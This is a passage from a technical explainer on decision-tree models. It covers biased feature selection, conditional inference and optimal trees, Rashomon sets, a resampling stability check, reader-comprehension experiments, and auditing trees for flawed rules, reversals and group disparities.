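The bias matters most when the real signals are weak. Petal length has 42 possible thresholds and petal width only 21, but both separate the species so well that luck adds little. In a second experiment, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category feature informative and left the other four as noise. They then grew random forests, which combine the votes of many trees grown on resampled data, and counted how often permutation importance put the informative feature first. They compared ordinary forests with forests built from conditional inference trees, which avoid the bias in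 choosing features:

| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Ordinary forest | Conditional inference forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With five features, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the ordinary forest did no better than guessing when the signal was weakest. Impurity importance did worse still and failed to single out the informative feature even at the strongest signal. The ordinary forest also predicted less accurately than the conditional inference forest, with an error rate of 40% compared with 34% at the strongest signal, where the lowest possible rate was 30%.

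### Choosing the feature before the threshold

Conditional inference trees remove the advantage by choosing the feature first and looking at thresholds only afterwards. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, in *ctree*, describe the procedure, which in outline runs as follows at each node:

1. For each feature, measure how strongly it is associated with the outcome among the cases in the node.
2. Work out how often an association at least that strong would arise if the outcomes were shuffled among the cases. This share is the feature's p-value.
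3. Adjust the smallest p-value for the number of features tested. If it is still not below a chosen level, such as 0.05, make the node a leaf.
4. Otherwise, select the feature with the smallest p-value and search for the best split on that feature alone.

The p-value already allows for the number of categories, so features of different kinds can be compared fairly. The usual adjustment for testing m features replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)^m. With four features, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.039, which is low enough to split the node at the 0.05 level. With ten, it becomes 0.096, and the node stays a leaf. The test therefore also limits the size of the tree. In the experiment with five irrelevant features, Strobl and colleagues found no bias in trees grown this way.

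The method can be slow because the classical version may need many permutations and a full scan of thresholds at every node, according to *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026). Near-ties also remain after the bias is removed, so two features with almost equal p-values can still swap places when the data change. The method still tests features one at a time, so it doesn't help with those that are informative only in combination.

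### When no single split helps

The standard example of such a combination is exclusive-or, the rule that gives "yes" when exactly one of two features is true. Splitting on either feature alone does not lower the impurity, but a tree of depth 2 makes no errors. A program that splits only when doing so lowers the impurity therefore stops at the root and misclassifies about half the cases.

Suppose each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ occurs 25 times, and the data also contain an irrelevant feature, x₃, that happens to put 26 "yes" and 24 "no" cases on one side and the reverse on the other. Splitting on x₃ lowers the impurity by 0.0008, more than splitting on either useful feature does, so a greedy program that accepts any improvement puts x₃ at the root. With a depth limit of 2, only one test remains on each side, so the tree cannot test both x₁ and x₂, as the rule requires.

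In *Improving the precision of classification trees*, Loh (2009) tried a harder version with 1,000 cases on a 4 × 4 chessboard, where the colour of a square determines the class, and added eight noise features. Rpart grew a tree with 13 leaves, but only three of its 12 splits used either of the two relevant features, and it misclassified 347 of the training cases. The conditional inference program made no split, so it misclassified all 480 cases in the smaller class. Loh's own program tests pairs of features when no single feature looks useful, then searches two levels of splits at once. Its tree had 19 leaves, used only the two relevant features and misclassified four cases.

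A signal is rarely as completely hidden in real data as it is in a chessboard. On about half of Loh's 46 datasets, all the tree programs he compared had similar error rates. Still, a tree may omit a feature because that feature helps only in combination with another.

### Searching over whole trees

Optimal-tree programs avoid this problem by scoring complete trees. They look for the tree T, up to a chosen depth, with the lowest Obj(T), which is the error rate plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. CART uses the same measure for pruning, but applies it only to pruned versions of one greedy tree, whereas an optimal search covers every tree within the depth limit. On the exclusive-or data with λ = 0.01, a single leaf scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 and the exact four-leaf tree scores 0 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the search finds the exact tree even though its first split doesn't reduce the error by itself.

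Trying every tree would take far too long. The fastest programs use branch and bound, which discards large sets of trees without evaluating each one. If the program has found a tree with an objective of 0.18 and can prove that no tree with x₁ at the root scores below 0.20, it drops all the trees with that root. It also stores and reuses the best subtree for each group of cases, since splitting on x₁ and then x₂ produces the same groups as splitting in the reverse order. Even so, the number of groups of cases to consider can grow as (2k)^d for k yes-or-no features and depth d. With 100 features and a depth of 5, that is 320 billion.

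Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found a compromise that needs less computation. They observed that in near-optimal trees, greedy choices reduce accuracy much more near the root than near the leaves. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches all combinations of splits in the top levels, with greedy splits below them. It then fixes the top levels and replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. For a tree of depth 5, it searches the top two levels in full.

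On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, a program that finds an optimal tree took about 1,000, and a faster variant of SPLIT usually took about one. Across the datasets, SPLIT's trees were about as accurate on test data as optimal trees with similar numbers of leaves. For very small trees, the optimal program was already so fast that SPLIT's preparation time could make SPLIT slower.

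Optimal trees are usually only slightly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the difference averaged 1 to 2 percentage points, with gaps of up to 10 points on some datasets. They also prove that, for any depth limit, there are data on which SPLIT gets nearly everything right while a greedy program does little better than a coin toss.

Searching for the optimal tree avoids the quirks of greedy splitting, but the result still depends on the sample. Deleting the same two versicolor flowers as before also changes the best three-leaf iris tree. The tree that separates versicolor from virginica by width still makes six errors, but the one that separates them by length now makes five. Bertsimas and Digalakis describe optimal trees as more stable than greedy ones but still unstable.

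### How many good trees there are

The best tree often beats the next one by so little that it makes more sense to look at all the good ones. The set of all models of a given kind that score within a small margin of the best is the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same killing. If T* is the best tree and ε the margin, the set contains every tree T with

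Obj(T) ≤ Obj(T*) + ε

All four iris trees in the table above belong to it when ε is 0.02, because they each have three leaves and one extra error in 150 adds only 0.007 to the objective.

McTavish and colleagues counted the trees in this set for four datasets. They limited the depth to 3, set a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 0.02, and averaged the counts over five divisions of each dataset. They then counted again, treating predictively equivalent trees as one.

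| Dataset | Trees in the set | Distinct functions | Distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 2,135 | 17% |
| Coupon (accepting a shopping coupon) | 666 | 55 | 8% |
| Wine (quality rating) | 6,936 | 1,409 | 20% |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 4,657 | 19% |

Most of the apparent variety is therefore duplication. Some trees are trivial duplicates because they end a path with a split whose two leaves make the same prediction. Removing only those trees reduces the COMPAS count to 3,913. Most of the other duplicates use the same splits in a different order.

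Thousands of distinct functions remain on three of the datasets, but each count depends on the margin, the depth limit and the thresholds the program may use. The counts also varied between the five divisions, by about 9,000 trees for Wisconsin. Two functions count as distinct even if they differ only where there are no cases, as the first two iris trees do.

The margin means more in larger datasets. With 569 tumours, 2% is about 11 cases, so the data can hardly show which of two such trees is better. With 6,907 defendants, it is 138 cases, so some of the COMPAS trees in the set are probably worse than the best one, rather than just scoring lower by chance.

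Many good trees can still rely on the same features. McTavish and colleagues measured how much the near-optimal COMPAS trees relied on each of the seven features, and repeated the calculation on resampled data. Only age, juvenile crimes and the number of prior offences ever had an importance above zero. The trees combine these three features differently, so an analyst can report the features with much more confidence than any single diagram.

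### A resampling check

Listing a whole Rashomon set takes special software. A simpler check works with any tree program and shows which parts of a tree survive when the sample changes:

1. Fix the list of features, the depth limit and the pruning rule, then grow the tree on all the data.
2. Draw at least 100 random samples, each containing 63% of the cases, without using any case twice in a sample.
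3. Shuffle the order of the features before each fit, and change the random seed.
4. Grow and prune a tree on each sample in exactly the same way.
5. For each tree, record the root feature, every other feature it uses, the thresholds, and its prediction for every case in the full dataset.
6. Report how often each feature appears at the root and anywhere in the tree, the range of each threshold, and the cases whose predictions change.

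The second step differs from the usual bootstrap, which draws as many cases as the dataset has and allows repeats. Strobl and colleagues found that repeats exaggerate chance associations, most of all for features with many categories, and that sampling without repeats avoids this. The proportion comes from the bootstrap, where a sample contains about 63% of the different cases in the dataset.

The third step, shuffling the columns, exposes ties between features. On the irises, petal length and petal width separate setosa equally well in almost every sample. Without shuffling, rpart would put petal length at the root every time, and that choice would look perfectly stable even though it depended only on the order of the columns. With shuffling, each feature should appear at the root about half the time.

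A change of threshold matters only if it changes predictions. The iris threshold of 2.45 cm is the midpoint of a gap that ends at 3.0 cm. Only one flower has a petal of that length, and about 37% of bootstrap samples leave it out. In those samples, the threshold usually moves to 2.6 cm, but all 150 flowers stay on the same side. Replacing petal width with petal length at the second split, however, changes the prediction for nine flowers.

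High persistence can mislead because the samples come from the same data and overlap heavily, so an accidental pattern in the full dataset will recur in many of them. To see how often that happens, the analyst can shuffle the outcomes among the cases and repeat the check. If a feature reaches the root in 60% of the real samples, that is weak evidence of a real pattern when some feature does so in 50% of the samples of the shuffled data. A stable tree can also be inaccurate. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) gives the example of a tree with one split, which may be the same in every sample even though the tree predicts badly because the data need three levels. The analyst should report accuracy on held-out cases alongside the persistence figures.

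For the irises, a report limited to the findings that persist would include that either petal length or petal width alone separates setosa from the other two species. It would put the boundary between versicolor and virginica near a petal width of 1.75 cm or a petal length of 4.75 cm, and list the nine flowers whose predicted species depends on which measurement the tree uses.

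## How large a tree people can read

The iris trees have three or four leaves and take about a minute to read. Trees grown on hospital or credit records are usually larger, and at some size a printed tree stops being useful even though it still shows the complete rule. That size depends on what the reader wants to do. A reader needs only one path to follow a single case, but every path to state the whole rule. To spot an error, they also have to know the subject well enough to notice that a path makes no sense.

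### Stepping through a tree by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discusses a demand called simulatability: a person should be able to take a case and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For trees, Lipton distinguishes two versions of this demand, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The two can be far apart. If every path in a tree has d tests, the tree has 2^d leaves, and writing out all its rules takes d × 2^d conditions:

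| Depth | Tests for one case | Leaves | Conditions in the full list of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 384 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |

Real trees rarely have every possible leaf, and merging repeated tests shortens some rules. Still, although a person can easily follow one case through a tree of depth 10, nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. Lipton therefore argues that trees are not inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

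Simulatability has no standard test, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly, while earlier work on linear models measured how far people's estimates were from the model's output.

### Experiments with readers

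The most detailed experiment on trees is by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They wrote 98 questions for researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people answered the first group of questions, and 52 of them completed the rest. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds by simple properties, such as whether they have feathers. Piltaver and colleagues varied one property of the tree at a time and rotated the order of the questions, so that practice would not favour particular trees. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

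| Task | What the reader had to do | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class the tree gives one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which properties would have to change, and which stay the same, for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find the property that sets the unusual members of a class apart | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

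Almost everyone found it easy to follow one case through the tree. The few errors in this task did not become more common as the questions got harder, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed them to random slips. The "discover" task, which requires scanning much of the tree, was far harder. In one of its trees, most birds reach one leaf and the few that cannot fly reach another, so the reader has to compare the two paths. Data-mining experts got 89% of the "discover" questions right and students 64%, although the students had taken at least an introductory course.

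Readers' speed depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf they needed to answer the question. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Additional leaves also slowed readers, but only when the question was not trivial. If the answer lies near the root, the reader can ignore the rest of the tree.

The result was different when people rated how hard a whole tree was to understand. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. This fits Lipton's distinction, since path length matters for a single prediction and the number of leaves matters for the whole model.

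The largest tree in the experiment had only 11 leaves, so the results do not show at what size trees become too large to read. Nearly all the features were yes-or-no properties of familiar animals, and Piltaver and colleagues call for tests in fields with more numerical features, such as medicine and lending. They also did not ask anyone to find a mistake in a tree. The closest task was validation, in which readers were given a statement to check. An auditor has to think of the suspicious statement first, so the 96% is weak evidence of how many errors an auditor would find.

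In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues had business students classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. Each case matches exactly one combination of conditions in a decision table, so a table for the two-test iris tree would have three entries. Tables may have helped because they keep all the conditions on a feature in one place, whereas a tree may scatter them over several levels. The models had only two classes, and the students had no experience with any of the formats, so the result may not hold for people who read trees regularly.

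In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. More rules give learners more knowledge but can also overload them. People's understanding of a tree correlated with its characteristics, so the researchers built a model to predict understanding and used it to choose which tree to teach. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification. The results suggest that designers can choose a tree for how well people understand it as well as for its accuracy, though a tree that suits trainees who must remember the rule may not suit someone with the diagram in front of them.

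In a much narrower experiment, Qian, Guo and Zhao (*ReShap*, 2026) gave 50 people a tree that imitates a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The participants worked out the tree's action in four game states and then rated their trust in it. They all used the same tree, so the experiment cannot show whether a smaller tree or another format would have been easier. The four questions also give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree starts by testing feature 13, so readers cannot retrace the answers without assuming a value for it.

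The features in that tree are outputs of a neural network and have no names or known meaning. A participant could compare a number with a threshold and get the right action without learning anything about the game. Lipton treats decomposability, meaning that each input and step has an intuitive explanation, as a separate requirement. The published drawings are also cut to a depth of three, whereas Qian and colleagues measured performance on the full trees. A reader who follows such a drawing correctly may still predict the wrong action for the full tree.

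Piltaver and colleagues tested tree diagrams and indented text, Huysmans and colleagues tested tables, trees and rules, and Qian and colleagues tested one diagram. None of them tested partition plots, so we can only guess that these plots help readers state the whole rule or notice an odd region.

### When a longer rule is more convincing

Understanding a rule is different from finding it convincing. In one experiment, crowd workers compared 158 pairs of learned rules and chose the more plausible rule in each pair. The rules in each pair applied to a similar share of cases, but one had more conditions. The workers tended to prefer the longer rules about edible mushrooms and quality of life in cities, but length made no clear difference for rules about traffic deaths and film ratings.

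People may prefer longer rules partly because of the conjunction fallacy. Adding a condition to a description can't increase the number of cases that fit it, but it can make the description resemble a typical case more closely and so seem more probable. Among workers who first had to pass a test on the meaning of "and", the preference for longer rules lost statistical significance for cities but remained for mushrooms.

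These results are about persuasion and do not show that people understand longer rules better. But they are a reason for caution with full paths, because a redundant condition might make an explanation more convincing without affecting the prediction.

### What a small tree costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by limiting a tree's depth varies a great deal between datasets. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 21 two-class datasets in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, with single trees limited to a depth of 4. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, which is 0.5 for a model that always predicts the same class.

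| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tests per case | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.790 | 2.54 | 6.1 |
| CART | 0.822 | 3.42 | 10.3 |
| Tree with multi-way splits | 0.832 | 2.95 | 20.6 |
| XGBoost (many trees) | 0.865 | – | – |

On average, a CART tree of this depth was 4.3 percentage points behind XGBoost. The gap was 18.5 points on the electricity dataset (0.727 against 0.912) but only 1.4 on the blood transfusion dataset, and the small tree was slightly ahead on the adult and bank-marketing datasets. SPLIT's low average is probably partly due to the use of balanced accuracy as the measure. SPLIT's search minimises the plain error rate, which can favour the more common class. On the adult dataset, its balanced accuracy was only 0.554.

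How well a small tree compares with other interpretable methods also depends on whether it predicts a class or a number. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with trees limited to a depth of 6. For two-class problems, most methods performed so similarly that no stable ranking emerged. For numerical outcomes, trees did better than plain linear models but clearly worse than the leading methods, such as explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature. One likely reason is that a tree of depth 6 can predict at most 64 different numbers, so it turns a smooth trend into steps. All the methods were interpretable, so these results do not show how much worse a small tree predicts than a black-box model.

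Whether more depth helps depends on the data. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), which builds trees with the help of a language model, reports stable accuracy at depths of 2 to 3 on a diabetes dataset with few features. On the nursery dataset, which has many categorical features, a depth of 4 was consistently better. An analyst can measure how much accuracy a depth limit gives up by growing trees of depth 2 to 6 and comparing them with XGBoost on the same held-out cases. The one-standard-error rule used for pruning can then guide the choice of depth.

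### Whether richer splits make a tree easier to read

Multi-way splits can keep a tree shallow by cutting a feature into more than two ranges, each with its own branch. On the iris data, a three-way split on petal width, at 0.8 and 1.75 cm, can replace two two-way splits. This reduces the depth from 2 to 1, but the reader still has to understand two thresholds and three leaves.

In any tree with numerical tests, the number of thresholds is one less than the number of leaves, because a split with b branches has b − 1 thresholds and adds b − 1 leaves by replacing one leaf with b. Based on the averages in the table above, the multi-way trees have about 20 thresholds and the CART trees have nine. A multi-way tree is quicker to follow for one case, but it has about twice as many thresholds to read.

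Park and colleagues also tested the effect of the extra branches alone. With the other settings fixed, allowing three branches per split instead of two raised the balanced accuracy from 0.820 to 0.833. The average path hardly changed, falling from 3.22 tests to 3.12, but the number of leaves rose from 9.5 to 16.0. On the MagicTelescope dataset, the multi-way trees had 77 leaves on average, compared with 14.8 for CART, but on the colic dataset they had only four, compared with 9.2, and were slightly more accurate.

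When readers in the Slovenian and Croatian experiment compared a nine-leaf tree with three-way splits to its two-way version, 42% saw little or no difference. The others had a clear preference but were evenly divided between the two versions. In the timed tasks, more branches per split slowed people down on the harder questions.

Upadhya and Cohen put the extra work into a curve at each node, called a shape function. They borrowed such curves from additive models, the family that includes explainable boosting machines, and used them to split cases. To build one, their program first grows a small CART tree on a single feature, which divides the feature into ranges. It then assigns each range to a branch so that the impurity after the split is as low as possible. Upadhya and Cohen also tested a version with up to three branches per node, and measured average accuracy on 26 datasets:

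| Maximum depth | CART | Shape functions, two branches | Shape functions, up to three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.9% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

The figures are best compared within a row, because all the methods oddly score higher at depth 2 than at depth 3. The curves alone add between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, and in each row the third branch adds more than the curves do. But comparing trees of equal depth favors those with three branches per node, which can have 81 leaves at depth 4, while trees with two branches can have only 16.

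In one of Upadhya and Cohen's example trees, three nodes would each need at least three more splits in an ordinary tree. They concede that a curve may take more effort to interpret than a single threshold. A curve may still be easier to read than the same ranges spread over several levels, but neither they nor Park and colleagues tested their trees on people.

### Choosing a size and a layout

Common limits on tree depth are based on custom. Guidotti and colleagues set the depth to 3 and say that this makes their tree more interpretable. Park and colleagues study trees up to depth 4, and Billa and colleagues stop at 6 because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. None of the three groups tested its limit with readers.

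Advice on layout and labels has somewhat better support, nearly all of it from Piltaver and colleagues. For some points, they measured how fast and accurately people answered. For others, they asked people to compare two drawings on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means the recommended version is much easier to understand.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Put common and important cases near the root | Measured: answers that need deeper leaves take longer |
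| Limit the number of leaves if people need the whole rule | Measured and rated, for trees with 3 to 11 leaves |
| Avoid negated statements | Measured: people check them more slowly and less accurately |
| Draw a diagram instead of printing indented text | Rated: 2.31 |
| Use meaningful names for features and classes | Rated: 1.54 |
| Put shorter branches on the left | Rated: 0.56 |
| Stop at a depth of 3, 4 or 6 | Custom |
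| Add a partition plot if the tree uses two features | Untested |

The rating for diagrams is probably somewhat too high, because the participants had already answered dozens of questions using the style of diagram that won. The preference for short branches on the left may depend on the reader's language, since all the participants were used to reading from left to right. If "yes" always goes left, the analyst can move a short branch to the left by reversing the test, for example from "below 2.45" to "at least 2.45".

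Reordering a tree's tests can move common cases closer to the root without changing any predictions. Suppose a tree predicts "yes" only if x₁ and x₂ are both true, and x₁ is true in 90% of cases but x₂ in only 20%. Testing x₁ first takes an average of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 tests per case, while testing x₂ first takes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, because most cases end at the first "no". A greedy program may not choose the order that needs fewer tests, so it is worth checking whether the same rule can be drawn in a better order.

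When a decision matters, the analyst should test the tree on the people who will use it. They can follow a few cases, describe the whole rule with the diagram covered, and look for a mistake the analyst has planted, such as a reversed threshold. Each task tests a different ability, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the other two. A small trial can reveal a serious problem but cannot rule one out. If 20 readers each follow one case and all get it right, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate still runs from 0 to 16%.

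## Auditing a decision that a tree makes

Someone who can follow a tree correctly may still approve a bad one. Judging whether an organisation should use the tree also takes knowledge of the law and the field, and data that the diagram does not contain. An audit can bring these in one at a time:

1. Write down the decision, the outcome the tree predicts and the cost of each kind of error.
2. List every feature the tree tests, and how the organisation computes it.
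3. Write each leaf as a rule, drop the redundant conditions, and check the rule against the law and with people who know the field.
4. Look for reversals, where a case that improves on one feature gets a worse outcome.
5. Run new cases through the tree, and count the cases and errors in each leaf and for each group.
6. Check whether any feature is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a feature the tree does not use, such as membership of a protected group.
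7. Record what the audit could not settle, and what evidence would settle it.

All this assumes that the tree itself makes the decision. If the tree only approximates another model, the auditor also has to check how closely it matches that model.

### Stating the question

In the 1990s, a research project at the University of Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a program on the records of 9,847 hospital patients to sort people into low and high risk. They then tested it on another 4,352, of whom 451 had died. The program could treat one kind of error as worse than the other, so they varied how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk":

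| Relative cost of calling a patient who died "low risk" | Accuracy | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 422 |
| 10 | 73.6% | 67.2% | 88 |
| 30 | 44.6% | 34.9% | 15 |

The most accurate model is useless for the decision because it classifies almost everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. The model in the last row achieves this, although it misclassifies more than half of all patients. An auditor who didn't know the model's purpose would probably have preferred the one in the first row.

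### Listing the features

Listing the features takes a few minutes for a small tree. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) measures the work of an audit by counting the conditions a reviewer has to read, both for the whole model and for an average prediction. The iris tree with two tests has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 conditions on its three paths, and a reviewer reads an average of 1.67 of them per flower. For a model that adds up 200 trees of depth 4, a reviewer may have to read 12,800 conditions in total and 800 for one prediction.

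The auditor then has to find out which laws cover the data on the list. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) studied how often decision-tree papers use legally regulated data. They searched two databases of scholarly articles for work in 12 sectors, such as healthcare, banking and education. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, extracted the features and sorted them into categories such as health, financial or location data. It then compared each feature with passages from 13 EU and US legal texts, including the EU's general data protection law (GDPR) and the US health privacy law (HIPAA).

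| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records found | 19,405 |
| Papers about decision trees | 8,386 |
| Of these, papers in the sector searched for | 4,686 |
| Of these, papers whose abstract clearly names a predictor | 596 |
| Predictors in those abstracts | 1,749 |
| Possible pairs of a predictor and a law | 9,256 |
| Pairs labelled "regulated" with high confidence | 2,329 |
| The same, corrected for labelling errors | about 967 |

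The correction is based on a sample of 1,000 records that a human reviewer checked without seeing the program's labels. These checks gave the precision of each of five stages, which is the share of the program's positive answers that were right. The product of the five is 0.941 × 0.923 × 0.760 × 0.800 × 0.786 = 0.415, so Veskoukis and Kalles keep only 41.5% of the pairs. Healthcare and pharmaceuticals account for more than half of the corrected total, and GDPR and HIPAA cover the most predictors. The use of regulated predictors per paper did not clearly jump in the year of a new law. It rose by an estimated 6%, with a 95% interval from an 11% fall to a 25% rise.

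The figure of 967 counts pairs of a predictor and a regulation, so a diagnosis that falls under both GDPR and HIPAA counts twice. It doesn't show what share of trees use regulated data, because 4,090 of the 4,686 papers were excluded when their abstracts did not clearly name a predictor. Many of those papers probably list their predictors in the main text. Using a regulated predictor can also be legal. For example, a hospital may be entitled to use a diagnosis.

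The study's main lesson for auditors is that a feature list often raises legal questions before anyone reads the rules. But the 13 texts cover areas such as privacy, security and payments, and none is a law against discrimination, so a feature can pass every check based on them and still put one group at a disadvantage.

### Checking the rules with experts

The Pittsburgh project also produced a well-known example of people catching a suspicious rule by reading a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer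 of them died. A doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive.

The model was a set of if-then rules, not a decision tree. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes six versions, with between 90 and 427 rules each. A patient could meet several rules at once, and if these disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. Each rule was as easy to read as a path in a tree, but one rule did not determine the prediction as a path does. The asthma rule does not appear in that paper. It is known from the 2015 account, whose first author had worked on the original project.

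Once the researchers had seen the rule, they could delete it. They had also trained neural networks, which were the most accurate models, and assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that too, but they decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive more intensive care and so appear to be at low risk.

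Giving up the networks sacrificed little accuracy on the data that Cooper and colleagues used, where the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. The loss was larger on another dataset, where the networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a weight, had an AUC of 0.77.

Testing on new patients would not have exposed the flaw in the asthma rule. Patients with asthma in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the rule would have held for them too. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to spot the flaw.

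But reading the rules did not reveal every problem in the data. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model (one curve per feature) to the same kind of records. It gave lower risks for asthma, but also for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also get faster and more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list and reports that the original rule set had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. An auditor who finds one such rule in a tree should therefore ask which other features could have the same problem, including features the tree doesn't use.

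The same abstract also calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong". A hospital forecasting deaths under its usual care should keep asthma in the model as a sign of lower risk, but the same rule is dangerous when deciding whether to send a patient home. This is another reason to write down the decision before judging the rules.

### Looking for reversals

The asthma rule looked odd on its own, but some problems appear only when the auditor compares two rules that each seem sensible. Consider an invented tree for loan applications. Its root tests whether the applicant earns less than $30,000 a year:

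- Below $30,000, approve if savings are at least $5,000; otherwise refuse.
- At $30,000 or more, approve if debts are below $10,000; otherwise refuse.

An applicant with $6,000 in savings, $12,000 in debts and an income of $29,000 gets the loan. If their income rises to $31,000, the tree rejects the application. A loan officer could read all four paths without objecting to any of them.

To find such reversals, the auditor first asks experts which features have an agreed better direction, such as higher income or lower debt. For each one, the auditor compares every favourable leaf with every unfavourable leaf. There is a reversal if one person could meet both leaves' conditions on all the other features, and a better value of the chosen feature would move that person from the favourable leaf to the unfavourable one. In the loan tree, the approved path for low incomes tests only savings, and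 the refused path for high incomes tests only debts. A person can meet both conditions, so a higher income can turn that person's approval into a refusal. The check resembles the leaf-by-leaf test for predictive equivalence, but with one feature free to change.

A reversal is a reason to investigate, but it may be justified. For some features, neither higher nor lower values are always better. In the additive model for pneumonia, for example, both very slow and very fast heart rates meant a higher risk. A reversal may also be an accident of the sample, and the resampling check shows whether it persists.

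### Counting outcomes for each group

A rule can pass all these checks and still affect two groups very differently. Suppose an employer's tree rejects every applicant with a career gap of a year or more and shortlists everyone else. The tree never sees which group an applicant belongs to. A thousand people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B:

| Leaf | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
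| Career gap of a year or more | Reject | 150 | 240 |
| No such gap | Shortlist | 450 | 160 |
| Share shortlisted | | 75% | 40% |

Group B's rate is 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 times group A's. The diagram doesn't show this disparity. It has one test, which is the same for everyone, and no reversal, since a longer gap never helps. To see the disparity, an auditor has to join data on group membership to the leaves.

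The usual US benchmark is the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under 29 CFR 1607.4(D), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach four fifths, the tree would have to shortlist 240 people from group B instead of 160.

The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. With 12 applicants from group A and five from group B, the same rates would mean shortlisting nine people from A and two from B. Shortlisting one more person from B would raise the ratio from 0.53 to 0.8, which meets the guideline. With a thousand applicants, a gap of 35 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

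A low ratio alone does not determine whether the rule is lawful. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US civil rights law in employment, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The employer would need evidence that people with career gaps do the job less well, and the tree contains none.

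The guideline's future is uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face liability for unintended disparities. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the Guidelines would not change. Whatever the guideline's legal status, an employer can use the calculation to find out what its tree does.

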